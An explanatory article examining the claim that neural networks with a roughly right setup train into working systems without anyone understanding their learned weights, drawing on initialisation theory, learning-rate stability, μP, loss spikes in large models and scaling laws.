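# Training neural networks into working systems without understanding how they configure themselves

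## What the claim says

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People write a training procedure that starts with random weights and changes them gradually until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples, but they do not choose the weights themselves. Face recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use such networks.

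Many people who build neural networks hold that if the setup is "roughly right", enough training will usually settle the details and produce a working system, and that nobody really needs to "understand at an engineering level" how the network has configured itself. The wording follows Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software maker, who reported the claim as part of the field's "lore" in an essay on ChatGPT (Wolfram, 2023).

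Wolfram made the original remark while explaining one design detail of language models. A model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, turns the token's position in the text into a second list of the same length, and adds the two lists. Wolfram knew of no particular science behind adding them; people had tried various things and this one seemed to work. He also qualified his remark with "usually". The general view is much broader, and whether it is true depends on exactly what it is taken to claim.

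### A function with adjustable weights

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total, giving f(w·x + b). A common choice of f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If f were linear, all the layers together would reduce to a single linear formula.

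Written out in full, a network is one function inside another. Memisevic (2015), in *Deep Learning*, gives the formula for a small one, leaving out the constants:

y(x) = W_out h(W₂₃ h(W₁₂ h(W₀₁ x)))

Each W is a table of weights and h is the bending function. The whole machine is a formula like this, though it can be very long. Wolfram's essay describes a network of 17 neurons that finds which of a few points is nearest to a given position, one of 2,190 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, and one of 60,650 neurons that distinguishes cats from dogs. GPT-3, the network ChatGPT ran on when he wrote, has 175 billion weights.

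### Changing one weight by hand

Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the loss, L(θ), where θ is all the weights and constants. A simple loss is the squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers, added up over the examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next.

The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes. For each weight it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one increased that weight slightly and left the others alone. The chain rule of calculus supplies all the slopes in a single backward pass through the layers. The method is known as backpropagation, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, credit it with indicating how a machine should change its internal parameters. Training then moves every weight a little way downhill:

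θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace with", and η is the learning rate, a small number that people set.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs wx. Suppose it is trained on one example, where x = 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026, and further steps bring w as close to 3 as needed.

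Other learning rates would also have worked. In this example, each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8η, so w converges to 3 for any learning rate η above 0 and below 0.25. This is a simple example of a setting that only needs to be "roughly right". At a rate of 0.3, however, the first step moves w to 5.8 and nearly doubles the loss to 31.36, and further training only increases it.

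Real training repeats this step for millions or billions of weights at once, usually on small random batches of examples, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent. The loss then resembles a hilly landscape in an enormous number of dimensions, and walking downhill leads at best to the bottom of a nearby valley, which may not be the deepest one. Wolfram reports that practitioners found, contrary to what one would expect, that training can be easier with many weights than with few, apparently because more weights give more directions in which to escape from a dead end.

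### The setup and the learned configuration

In the example above, people chose the setup, which consists of the formula wx, the training example, the squared loss, the starting weight, the update rule and the learning rate. Training produced the learned configuration, w = 3.

For a large network, the setup includes the architecture (the number and kinds of layers and how they connect), the data, the objective, the starting weights or a rule for drawing them at random, the optimiser (the update rule above or an elaboration of it) and the hyperparameters (settings that people choose and the network does not learn, such as the learning rate). The learned configuration is the trained weights, along with the features and computations they implement. When the network has one weight, anyone can see from it that the network multiplies by three. A person can also inspect every weight in a network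 with 175 billion of them, but would learn almost nothing from doing so.

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, turned this split into a theory of programming. His essay *Software 2.0* contrasts programs that people write line by line with programs made of network weights, which no human writes. Boykis (2017), in *Data ex machina*, quotes its central idea, that people specify some constraints on what the program should do, such as a set of example inputs and outputs, and leave a computer to search for a program that meets them. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Karpathy likens the dataset and the architecture to source code, and training to the compiler that turns source code into a finished program. The comparison works up to a point, but an ordinary compiler translates a procedure that somebody has already worked out, and an engineer can in principle trace the machine code back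 to the line it came from. Engineers can't do this with a trained network, because nobody worked out the procedure it follows.

People often confuse knowing how to train a network with knowing what the trained network does inside. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges illustrates the difference with a poem about bees that a chatbot wrote on request. Gyges can explain the matrices, the gradient descent and the training objective, since somebody had to write the code for all of them. Gyges also knows why the poem is about bees (that was the request) and where the material came from (the training data includes poems and text about bees). But Gyges cannot explain how the matrices produced the poem.

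Size only partly explains why trained networks are hard to understand. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained a network with only about 100 parameters to reproduce a simple function. He plotted every intermediate value and still found the route to the answer very complicated. He grants that engineers have learned an immense amount about building networks, but says they lack a "scientific big picture" of what goes on inside.

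Some apparent attacks on the folk view concern only the first kind of knowledge. In his 2019 practical guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy warns that anyone who insists on using the technology without understanding how it works is likely to fail. He mostly means understanding the data, the code and the training process, and he advises spending hours looking through examples before touching the network. His main worry is that mistakes in the setup can go unnoticed. For example, if someone mirrors the training images to get more of them but forgets to mirror the labels to match, the network may still do pretty well, because it can learn to detect the mirrored images and mirror its answers. A believer in the folk view could cite this case, since training made up for the mistake, but it also means that a decent score is poor evidence that the setup was correct.

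### Four claims in one sentence

In one sentence, the folk view is that if people get the setup roughly right and train for long enough, they will have a working system without needing to understand what is inside it. The trouble is in "needing". Needing it in order to get a system at all? To make the system better? To be justified in using it? There are at least four separate claims here:

- The possibility claim: people can train some working systems without anyone understanding their learned configuration.
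- The sufficiency claim: a roughly right setup and enough training will reliably produce a working system.
- The dispensability claim: understanding the learned configuration would add little of practical value.
- The deployment claim: good test results are enough to justify using a system whose learned configuration nobody understands.

One good example proves the possibility claim. To refute it, a critic would have to show that in every example either the system does not work or somebody understood it. That would be hard to show for Wolfram's digit recogniser, because its answers agree fairly well with human ones and he cannot say mathematically how it reaches them. Accepting the possibility claim does not require accepting the sufficiency claim. Someone who has watched nine training runs fail for every one that succeeded can agree that success is possible but deny that it is reliable.

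Failures would refute the sufficiency claim if they came from setups that competent people had judged roughly right and had trained for as long as they thought enough. They must make these judgements before they see the result. Otherwise any failure can be blamed on a wrong setup or too little training, and the claim becomes true by definition. Practical advice tends to have this form. For example, Wolfram says that a loss that levels off at too high a value is probably a sign that one should try changing the architecture. That is sensible, but it gives no way to find out whether the claim is false. As for the next claim, a person can be confident that training will work and still want to know what is inside the trained network, for instance to fix a fault without retraining the whole network.

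The claim that understanding is dispensable would be weakened if knowing a system's learned configuration let somebody predict, repair or improve the system in a way that more training and testing could not have matched with similar resources. A discovery that was merely interesting would not count against the claim.

A person can consistently see little use in understanding the inside of a trained network and still refuse to put it in charge of anything dangerous on the strength of a test score. Wolfram's argument offers one way to hold both positions. He argues that much of what happens in a trained network is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no general way to find out what it will do except by running every step. He expects limited pockets of regularity and no general explanation. If he is right, searching for such an explanation is largely wasted effort, and for the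 same reason nobody can guarantee that the network will not do something unexpected.

The deployment claim fails if systems with good test results go wrong in use so often, or so badly, that the results did not justify using them. The acceptable error rate depends on the job, and a photo album that files a dog under cats does little harm. Wolfram's essay shows one way a system could fail in use despite good test results. He trained several networks on the same examples, and they all fitted the examples about equally well but gave dramatically different answers outside the region the examples covered. Such failures would not show that understanding the network's interior was necessary, because better tests or a person checking the outputs might have been enough. The deployment claim can also hold without the sufficiency claim, since someone may trust a particular well-tested network and believe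 that its makers were lucky to get it.

### Who has said it

Well before the present boom, advocates of neural systems cited as an advantage that people can use them as black boxes, which learn a task without the user understanding the internal processes in detail. This is the possibility claim. It came with a caution that many errors come from users who pick the wrong network, architecture or training method for their problem, and that some understanding of what the network is doing, and how, leads to better use. Even then, this caution was a reason to doubt that understanding is dispensable.

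The plainest statement of the sufficiency claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google and soon to co-found OpenAI. He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed", provided that some setting of the weights is a good solution. He argued that such a setting exists for vision and speech. Human neurons are slow, yet people recognise things in a fraction of a second, so the brain must take only a small number of steps, each with a great many neurons working in parallel. A network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to do the same.

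This clever argument shows only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. For that, Sutskever relied on experience. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on talks by him and Jeff Dean of Google, says both men admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on empirical evidence. Lecture slides that Guerzhoy (2016) credits to Sutskever in *Overview* include the missing condition, saying that deep networks learn automatically "if you tune them right".

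The slogan is also broader than his confidence in 2015, which covered supervised learning, where people supply the right answer for every example. He called unsupervised learning, which does without those answers, mysterious, and said he could not even articulate what one should want from it. ChatGPT learned mostly from unlabelled text, so applying his 2015 remark to chatbots stretches it.

The best-known version of the view, that the models "just want to learn", also comes from Sutskever, but at second hand. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalled it in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Sutskever had said it to him when they met, just before OpenAI started, around 2015. "Want" is a figure of speech. While working on speech recognition at Baidu, Amodei had seen results improve in very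 consistent patterns when he added layers, trained for longer or put in more data, and Sutskever's remark persuaded him that the pattern was general. In explaining the remark, Amodei again included the conditions that the models need good data, enough room and no bad numerical conditioning.

That is the sufficiency claim, and Amodei has stuck to it. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, similar to what others call the scaling hypothesis. It holds that clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and a couple of items related to numerical stability. Playing down cleverness is different from playing down understanding, and the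 list is itself knowledge about how to train.

Amodei does not endorse the other claims. In the 2023 interview he said that nobody knows why scaling works so smoothly, and that although the loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, it is very hard to predict when a particular ability, such as arithmetic, will appear. He described mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a trained network, as a way to answer some of these questions, which suggests that he does not believe in dispensability. He also said that scale does not guarantee alignment, meaning that the system has the values its makers would want. If a "working system" must have good values as well as abilities, then Amodei does not accept even the sufficiency claim.

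In his remark, Wolfram makes the possibility claim without qualification and the sufficiency claim with the qualifier "usually". He also makes the dispensability claim, but only about getting a network to train. Karpathy described a choice between a model that is 90% accurate and that people understand, and one that is 99% accurate and that they do not. Anyone who chooses the second model for the extra nine percentage points is making the deployment claim, at least for that job.

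Gyges comes closest to saying that understanding hardly matters in practice: "You do not need to understand something to use it." Most drivers do not know in detail how their engine works, and for many medicines, nobody knows exactly how they work at the molecular level. The engine is a weak comparison because its designers do know how it works. Medicines are a better one, though regulators generally require trials on patients before a medicine can be sold. Gyges makes an exception for research, where the lack of understanding makes it much harder to verify that a model will do what people want "and not something else". That difficulty probably applies outside research too, since anyone deciding whether to put a system into use has to verify the same thing.

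## What counts as a roughly right setup

"Roughly right" has no single meaning for a whole setup, because how far off a setting can be without doing much harm depends on which setting it is, and often on the other settings. For example, doubling the number of attention heads (the parts that compare tokens with one another) in a language model lowers its loss by about 1%, while halving the variance of the starting weights in a 30-layer image network can stop it from learning.

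### The size of the starting weights

Training begins from random weights, and somebody has to choose their typical size. Every layer multiplies the signal by its weights, so even a slight tendency to shrink or amplify the signal compounds with depth.

The effect can be worked out exactly for a simple ReLU network. Suppose each neuron receives n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before. Draw its weights independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has variance σ²/n (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and set the constants to zero. Before the ReLU, the neuron's total is z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Squaring z gives n terms of the form wᵢ²xᵢ², plus cross-terms of the form wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ. The cross-terms average out to zero because the weights are independent and have mean zero. Writing E for an average, what remains is

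E[z²] = n × (σ²/n) × E[x²] = σ² E[x²]

Since z is as likely to be negative as positive, the ReLU halves the mean square by zeroing the negative values. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared activation by σ²/2, and L layers multiply it by (σ²/2)^L.

With σ² = 2, the signal at the fiftieth layer has the same mean square as at the first. With σ² = 1, fifty layers multiply the mean square by (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. With σ² = 2.2, only 10% too large, they multiply it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

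The more layers a network has, the more accurate σ² has to be. Suppose a network can tolerate a thousandfold change in the mean square in either direction. Then σ² can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 8 with 5 layers, but only from about 1.74 to 2.30 with 50 layers.

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues derived the rule σ² = 2 and showed that nearly the same condition keeps gradients from vanishing or exploding as they pass back through the layers. Glorot and Bengio's 2010 rule, which was in common use before then, amounts to σ² = 1 because they assumed linear neurons and so had no halving to account for.

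He and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a network with 14 layers, the error rate was 33.90% with the old rule and 33.82% with the new one, which is no real difference. With 22 layers, both networks learned, but the one using the new rule started improving earlier. With 30 layers, the network using the old rule stalled completely, and further training did not help.

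By the formula, the old rule makes the typical size of the signal (the square root of its mean square) too small by a factor of 128 after 14 layers, 2,048 after 22 and about 33,000 after 30. Kaiming He and colleagues also studied a network from another team, VGG, which had given all starting weights the same spread whatever the width of the layer. They calculated that its gradients would be about 17,000 times too small when they reached the early layers, which may be why VGG's deeper networks had trouble training. These networks differ in too many ways to give a precise limit, but it probably lies between a factor of 2,000, at which a network could still train, and a factor of 17,000.

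The 30-layer network is a fair counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Competent researchers had published the old rule in advance, and more training did not fix the network. It is also a good example of the silent mistakes Karpathy warned about, because anyone who tested the old rule at 14 layers would have concluded that it was fine.

People found ways around the problem before they had the formula. The VGG team first trained a network with 8 convolutional layers and used its weights as starting weights for the deeper ones. This worked but took longer, and the formula made the extra step unnecessary. Perhaps, as a defender of the folk view could argue, trial and error would eventually have solved the problem without the formula.

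The formula began as a heuristic argument. Quynh Nguyen proved it rigorously six years later in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* (2021). The rule is still in everyday use, and the course text *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes it the default for ReLU networks. The text also notes that, strictly speaking, the rule preserves the mean square rather than the variance, because activations after a ReLU do not average to zero.

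A very deep network can respond to every input in almost the same way even when the mean square of its signal stays steady. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) splits the mean square into a part that varies from input to input and a part that does not. In wide, fully connected networks with σ² = 2, the part that varies vanishes as depth increases, so the signal stays strong but carries less and less information about which input produced it.

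### Making the starting weights matter less

One way to make networks less sensitive to the choice of σ² is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015. The network takes each neuron's total, subtracts its average over the current batch of examples and divides by its spread. If all of a layer's weights are ten times too large, the totals and their spread are too, and the division cancels the error. Batch normalisation also solves the subtler problem, because it makes each neuron's total vary across inputs by a fixed amount.

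Another is the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x). Suppose F is a few ordinary layers that together multiply the mean square of their input by a. If the last weights in F have mean zero, the cross-terms between x and F(x) average out, and the block multiplies the mean square by 1 + a. This is never less than 1, so the signal cannot die away. It can still explode, since with a = 1 fifty blocks multiply the mean square by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With a = 1/50 they multiply it by only 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, and smaller values of a are also safe for the signal. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) derives a similar rule, that the weight variance must shrink in proportion to the number of layers to keep the signal from diverging.

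Much of the tolerance that practitioners now enjoy exists because people designed it in. Someone who picks a standard architecture today can start from almost any sensible weights partly because of this work, even if they don't know the arithmetic behind it.

Designers of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, have to decide where in each block to put the normalisation. *KiteNorm* (2026) compares a common arrangement, pre-norm, with a new one in models of 1.3 billion parameters. The pre-norm models had sudden jumps in the loss at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and diverged at 0.005. The models with the new normalisation had no such jumps at any learning rate tested. The new method includes a penalty that keeps variances in check, but adding this penalty to a 12-layer pre-norm model made training clearly less stable.

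### The size of the steps

The learning rate also has an upper limit. For a single weight w, suppose the loss is L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the best value of w and λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope is λ(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be less than 2/λ. In the one-weight example, λ is 8, so the limit is 0.25.

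With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another, and the most sharply curved direction sets the limit on the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, which makes the limit 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, training converges in both directions, though in the flatter one the distance to the minimum shrinks by only 9% per step. At 0.11, training diverges because it diverges in the sharper direction, even though it still converges in the flatter one.

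The limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by the largest curvature, called the sharpness, and it changes during training because the sharpness does. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so the limit fell from about 0.32 to 0.0009. Someone choosing a learning rate by measuring the sharpness at the start could not have known how far the limit would fall.

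At ordinary learning rates, training can reach the sharpness limit without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their learning rate was 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, further each time, as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, but it then went on falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around 200. In another run, they lowered the learning rate partway through from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit to 300, and the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

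They named this regime the edge of stability. The formula is correct for a loss with fixed curvature, but in a neural network the curvature adjusts to the learning rate. A loss with two weights, L(x, y) = ½yx², shows how this can happen. Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and a step of gradient descent makes these changes:

x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y − ½ηx²

If y is above 2/η, x swings back and forth by growing amounts. As the swings grow, the second line pushes y down faster, until y falls below 2/η and the swings die away. In a real network, ordinary training also tends to push the sharpness up, and the two effects balance near the limit.

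*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and rigorously explains why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since developed a general quantitative account of the balancing effect. It adds that, for several optimisers, researchers can now model the whole path of training in realistic networks as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature.

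This account covers only training in which every step uses the whole dataset, which hardly anyone does in practice. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, though the learning rate and the batch size still strongly affect it. Researchers also lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises, except in simplified networks.

The results help explain why people can choose a learning rate by rule of thumb. Within a broad range, training moves to a region where the chosen rate is just about stable. Very small rates slow training down. In one comparison by Cohen and colleagues, training took 3,700 steps at a rate small enough to stay below the stability limit throughout, and 1,000 steps at a larger rate. Two roughly right learning rates can still produce different networks, and these can differ in how well they perform on new data.

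### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

People have traditionally found good hyperparameters by trying many values and keeping the best. This is affordable for a small model, but a full training run of a very large one is too expensive to repeat fifty times. Copying a small model's settings is risky because the best learning rate changes with the size of the network.

A rough calculation shows why the right learning rate depends on a network's width. At the start of training, a neuron's n weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, their weighted contributions partly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 however large n is. Training then moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the changes tend to reinforce one another instead of cancelling. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning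 rate η, whatever the size of its gradient, so a single step can change the neuron's total by as much as about nη. With η = 0.0001, that is 0.1 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs, but 1 for a neuron with 10,000, which is as large as the signal itself. To keep the effect of a step the same as n grows, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The theory behind μP (maximal update parameterisation) makes this kind of argument precise. As Simon and colleagues explain, it splits a setting such as the learning rate into two factors, η = η₀ × widthᶜ, and identifies which exponents c still give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. Some exponents make training explode or do nothing. With the rest, the network's internal features either stay frozen in their initial state or change as it learns. Most tasks require the features to change, and μP is the set of exponents that lets them do so.

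If the method works, the best η₀ should be about the same for narrow and wide networks. Yang and co-workers tested this in 2022 by training Transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. With standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With μP, it stayed nearly constant, so an engineer could find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one.

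Theory has replaced much of the search here, but practitioners still have to find η₀ by experiment, now on a small model. Simon and colleagues note that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the weights converge at moderate widths and largely determine the best settings.

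A similar rule connects the learning rate to the batch size. In stochastic gradient descent, doubling both and taking half as many steps leaves training nearly unchanged. For optimisers like Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. So a learning rate that is right for one batch size and width may be wrong for another, and these rules give roughly the size of the correction.

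### Choices that hardly matter

For some choices, the folk view holds up very well. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a language model with about a trillion parameters, compares two options for the number of attention heads. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with a similar design, had about twice as many heads as layers. The Kimi team trained smaller models with either as many heads as layers or twice as many, at four levels of computation. Doubling the heads reduced the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. But in the full-size model, it would have increased the computation needed to run the model on very long texts by 83%, so the team chose the smaller number.

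Another choice in the same model made a bigger difference. Kimi K2 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many alternative sub-networks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for any one token. The team estimated that a design using one expert in 8 would need 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given loss as a design using one in 48. The one-in-8 design would still have trained, but less efficiently, which is probably the usual result of choosing the wrong shape for a network.

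Simon and colleagues describe work by Kaplan and others, from 2020 and earlier, in which the final loss within one family of architectures depended only on the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. On image tasks, convolutional networks and Transformers, which process images in different ways, performed similarly when researchers gave them the same computation, data and training recipe. Two types of image generator with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

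These results call for caution because the image comparison came out even only after the researchers matched the training recipes, and finding a good recipe takes skill. Timothy Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that researchers often have to revise their conclusions about which architecture or algorithm performs best when they change or widen the experimental conditions. Someone who holds the folk view may conclude that the differences never mattered much. These revisions also mean that an improvement measured in one setup may fail to carry over to another, as the penalty in *KiteNorm* did.

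Small details sometimes matter. Kaiming He and colleagues changed the ReLU in their 14-layer network so that it multiplied negative numbers by a small learned factor instead of replacing them with zero. This added 13 parameters to the network and cut the error rate from 33.82% to 32.71%. The factor-of-two mistake in the variance of the starting weights had made no measurable difference in the same network.

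### Spikes in large training runs

The strongest evidence against reading "roughly right" loosely is that training very large models can go wrong even though their builders are experts with every reason to get the setup right. The problem is often a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. A small spike may be harmless, but a bad one can ruin the run, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights.

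The Kimi team ran into instability after switching to Muon, a recent optimiser that gets more out of each token of training data than the usual choice. In an attention head, the model computes a "query" for one token and a "key" for another, then multiplies them to get a score called a logit. The logit determines how much the first token draws on the second. When the team trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, the largest logits soon passed 1,000. Logits that large usually lead to spikes in the loss, and sometimes to divergence.

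Their remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights directly. If a head's largest logit S exceeds 100 in a training step, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights each by √(100/S). If S is 400, this halves both sets of weights, so the logit, which depends on their product, falls to a quarter of its value, or 100. With QK-Clip, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. The largest logits stayed at the cap for about the first 30% of training, then fell on their own.

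In this case, the engineers could explain why their fix worked. According to a blog post on the method, *QK-Clip*, a logit cannot be larger than the product of the sizes of the two token vectors and the two weight matrices. Normalisation keeps the token vectors from growing, so if the logits explode, the weights must be growing. Clipping the weights therefore addresses the cause.

Logits above 100 are not always a problem, however. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary working model. They hardly changed during further training, so they didn't need clipping. How to clip also depends on the architecture. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using QK-Clip in a model where several heads share one set of key weights. In early experiments, the clipping rule repeatedly shrank the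 shared weights, faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. The team had to change how it divided the shrinking between queries and keys.

DeepSeek could explain its fixes less fully. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 6 of its 384 experts for each token. During training, the loss spiked, and restoring an earlier copy of the weights helped only until the next spike. The engineers found that the spikes always came with abnormally large values in the expert layers, and the mechanism for choosing experts seemed to make those values worse.

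The engineers adopted two remedies. One caps certain values inside the network at 10. The other chooses the experts for each token using the weights from some steps earlier, so that the choice of experts no longer changes at the same time as the rest of the network. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the system uses it only when a spike occurs. It goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, trains with the older weights choosing the experts for a while, and then returns to normal. Both remedies worked, but the engineers write that a full theoretical understanding of why "remains an open question".

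Spikes remain a normal part of large-scale training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a different family of models from Kimi K2, counts them in training runs for models of up to 375 billion parameters and finds that the size of the gradient gave little advance warning. *EnergyCal* (2026) compares two training recipes for mixture-of-experts models. One reduced the average number of spike episodes from 37.3 to 3.3 and produced a better final model, but every run finished, including those with dozens of spikes.

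This gives the sufficiency claim some support, since the large models did get trained and their builders needed no complete theory to do it. But published reports are a biased sample, because companies seldom report on the runs they abandon. DeepSeek's first setup was also a very strong candidate for "roughly right", and its engineers reported that it was not stable enough without further intervention. For models at this scale, the sufficiency claim is more plausible if the setup includes experienced people who watch the run and change it when something goes wrong.

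Those people need to know a lot, but almost all of it is about the training process. The rule for starting weights is the same whether the network will recognise dogs or translate Japanese. The sharpness is a single number for a network with millions of weights, and with μP they can choose a good learning rate for a model before building it. DeepSeek's engineers came closest to studying the learned configuration, because they had to look inside the network to find which layers contained the abnormal values. They could still stop the spikes without knowing what any of the 384 experts had learned to do.

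## What counts as enough training

Even when the setup is good and training is stable, somebody has to decide how large the network should be, how much data to train it on and when to stop. For large language models, people usually make these decisions with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation.

### The scaling formula

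Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Given plenty of data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss fell as a power of the computation C:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times as much computation reliably lowers the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes slightly over a million times as much computation (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

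A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and no model can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their curves would have to flatten out, though they saw no sign of it yet. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula and fitted it to more than 400 models:

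L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network being too small to match the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

The formula's five constants have to come from experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated them from data they recovered from one of the Hoffmann team's graphs:

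L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

We can use these numbers to compare Gopher and Chinchilla, two models trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it an extra loss of 0.050 for its size and 0.132 for its data, and a total loss of 2.000. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 0.081 for size, 0.075 for data and a total of 1.974. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

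The floor also limits how much more computation can help. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times as much data would take about 100 times the computation. The formula predicts that this would lower the loss by 4%, whereas a pure power law with exponent 0.05 predicts 21%. No amount of computation would halve Chinchilla's loss, because half of that loss is below the floor of 1.8172.

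### How experts misjudged it

According to Kaplan and colleagues, someone with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. By then, several groups had trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that one of these models, Gopher, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much data.

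Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it over a run, on a schedule that ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of the amount of data. Partway through the schedule, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. Kaplan and colleagues therefore underestimated what a model could learn from less data, which contributed to their advice to use extra computation mainly to train larger models.

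The second team also made a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that its fitted formula implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20 and its other two methods agreed with that ratio. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. Refitting the same formula correctly gives about 20. The error went unnoticed for about two years in one of the best-known results in the field.

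Work on the formula continues. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the team's methods. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object to the plus sign between the last two terms, which implies that the benefit of extra data does not depend on the size of the model. In their measurements it does: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They propose

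L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Hoffmann formula when k = 1. On their own set of training runs, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range was 5.17% with the old formula and 0.70% with the new one. On another team's runs, the improvement was only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

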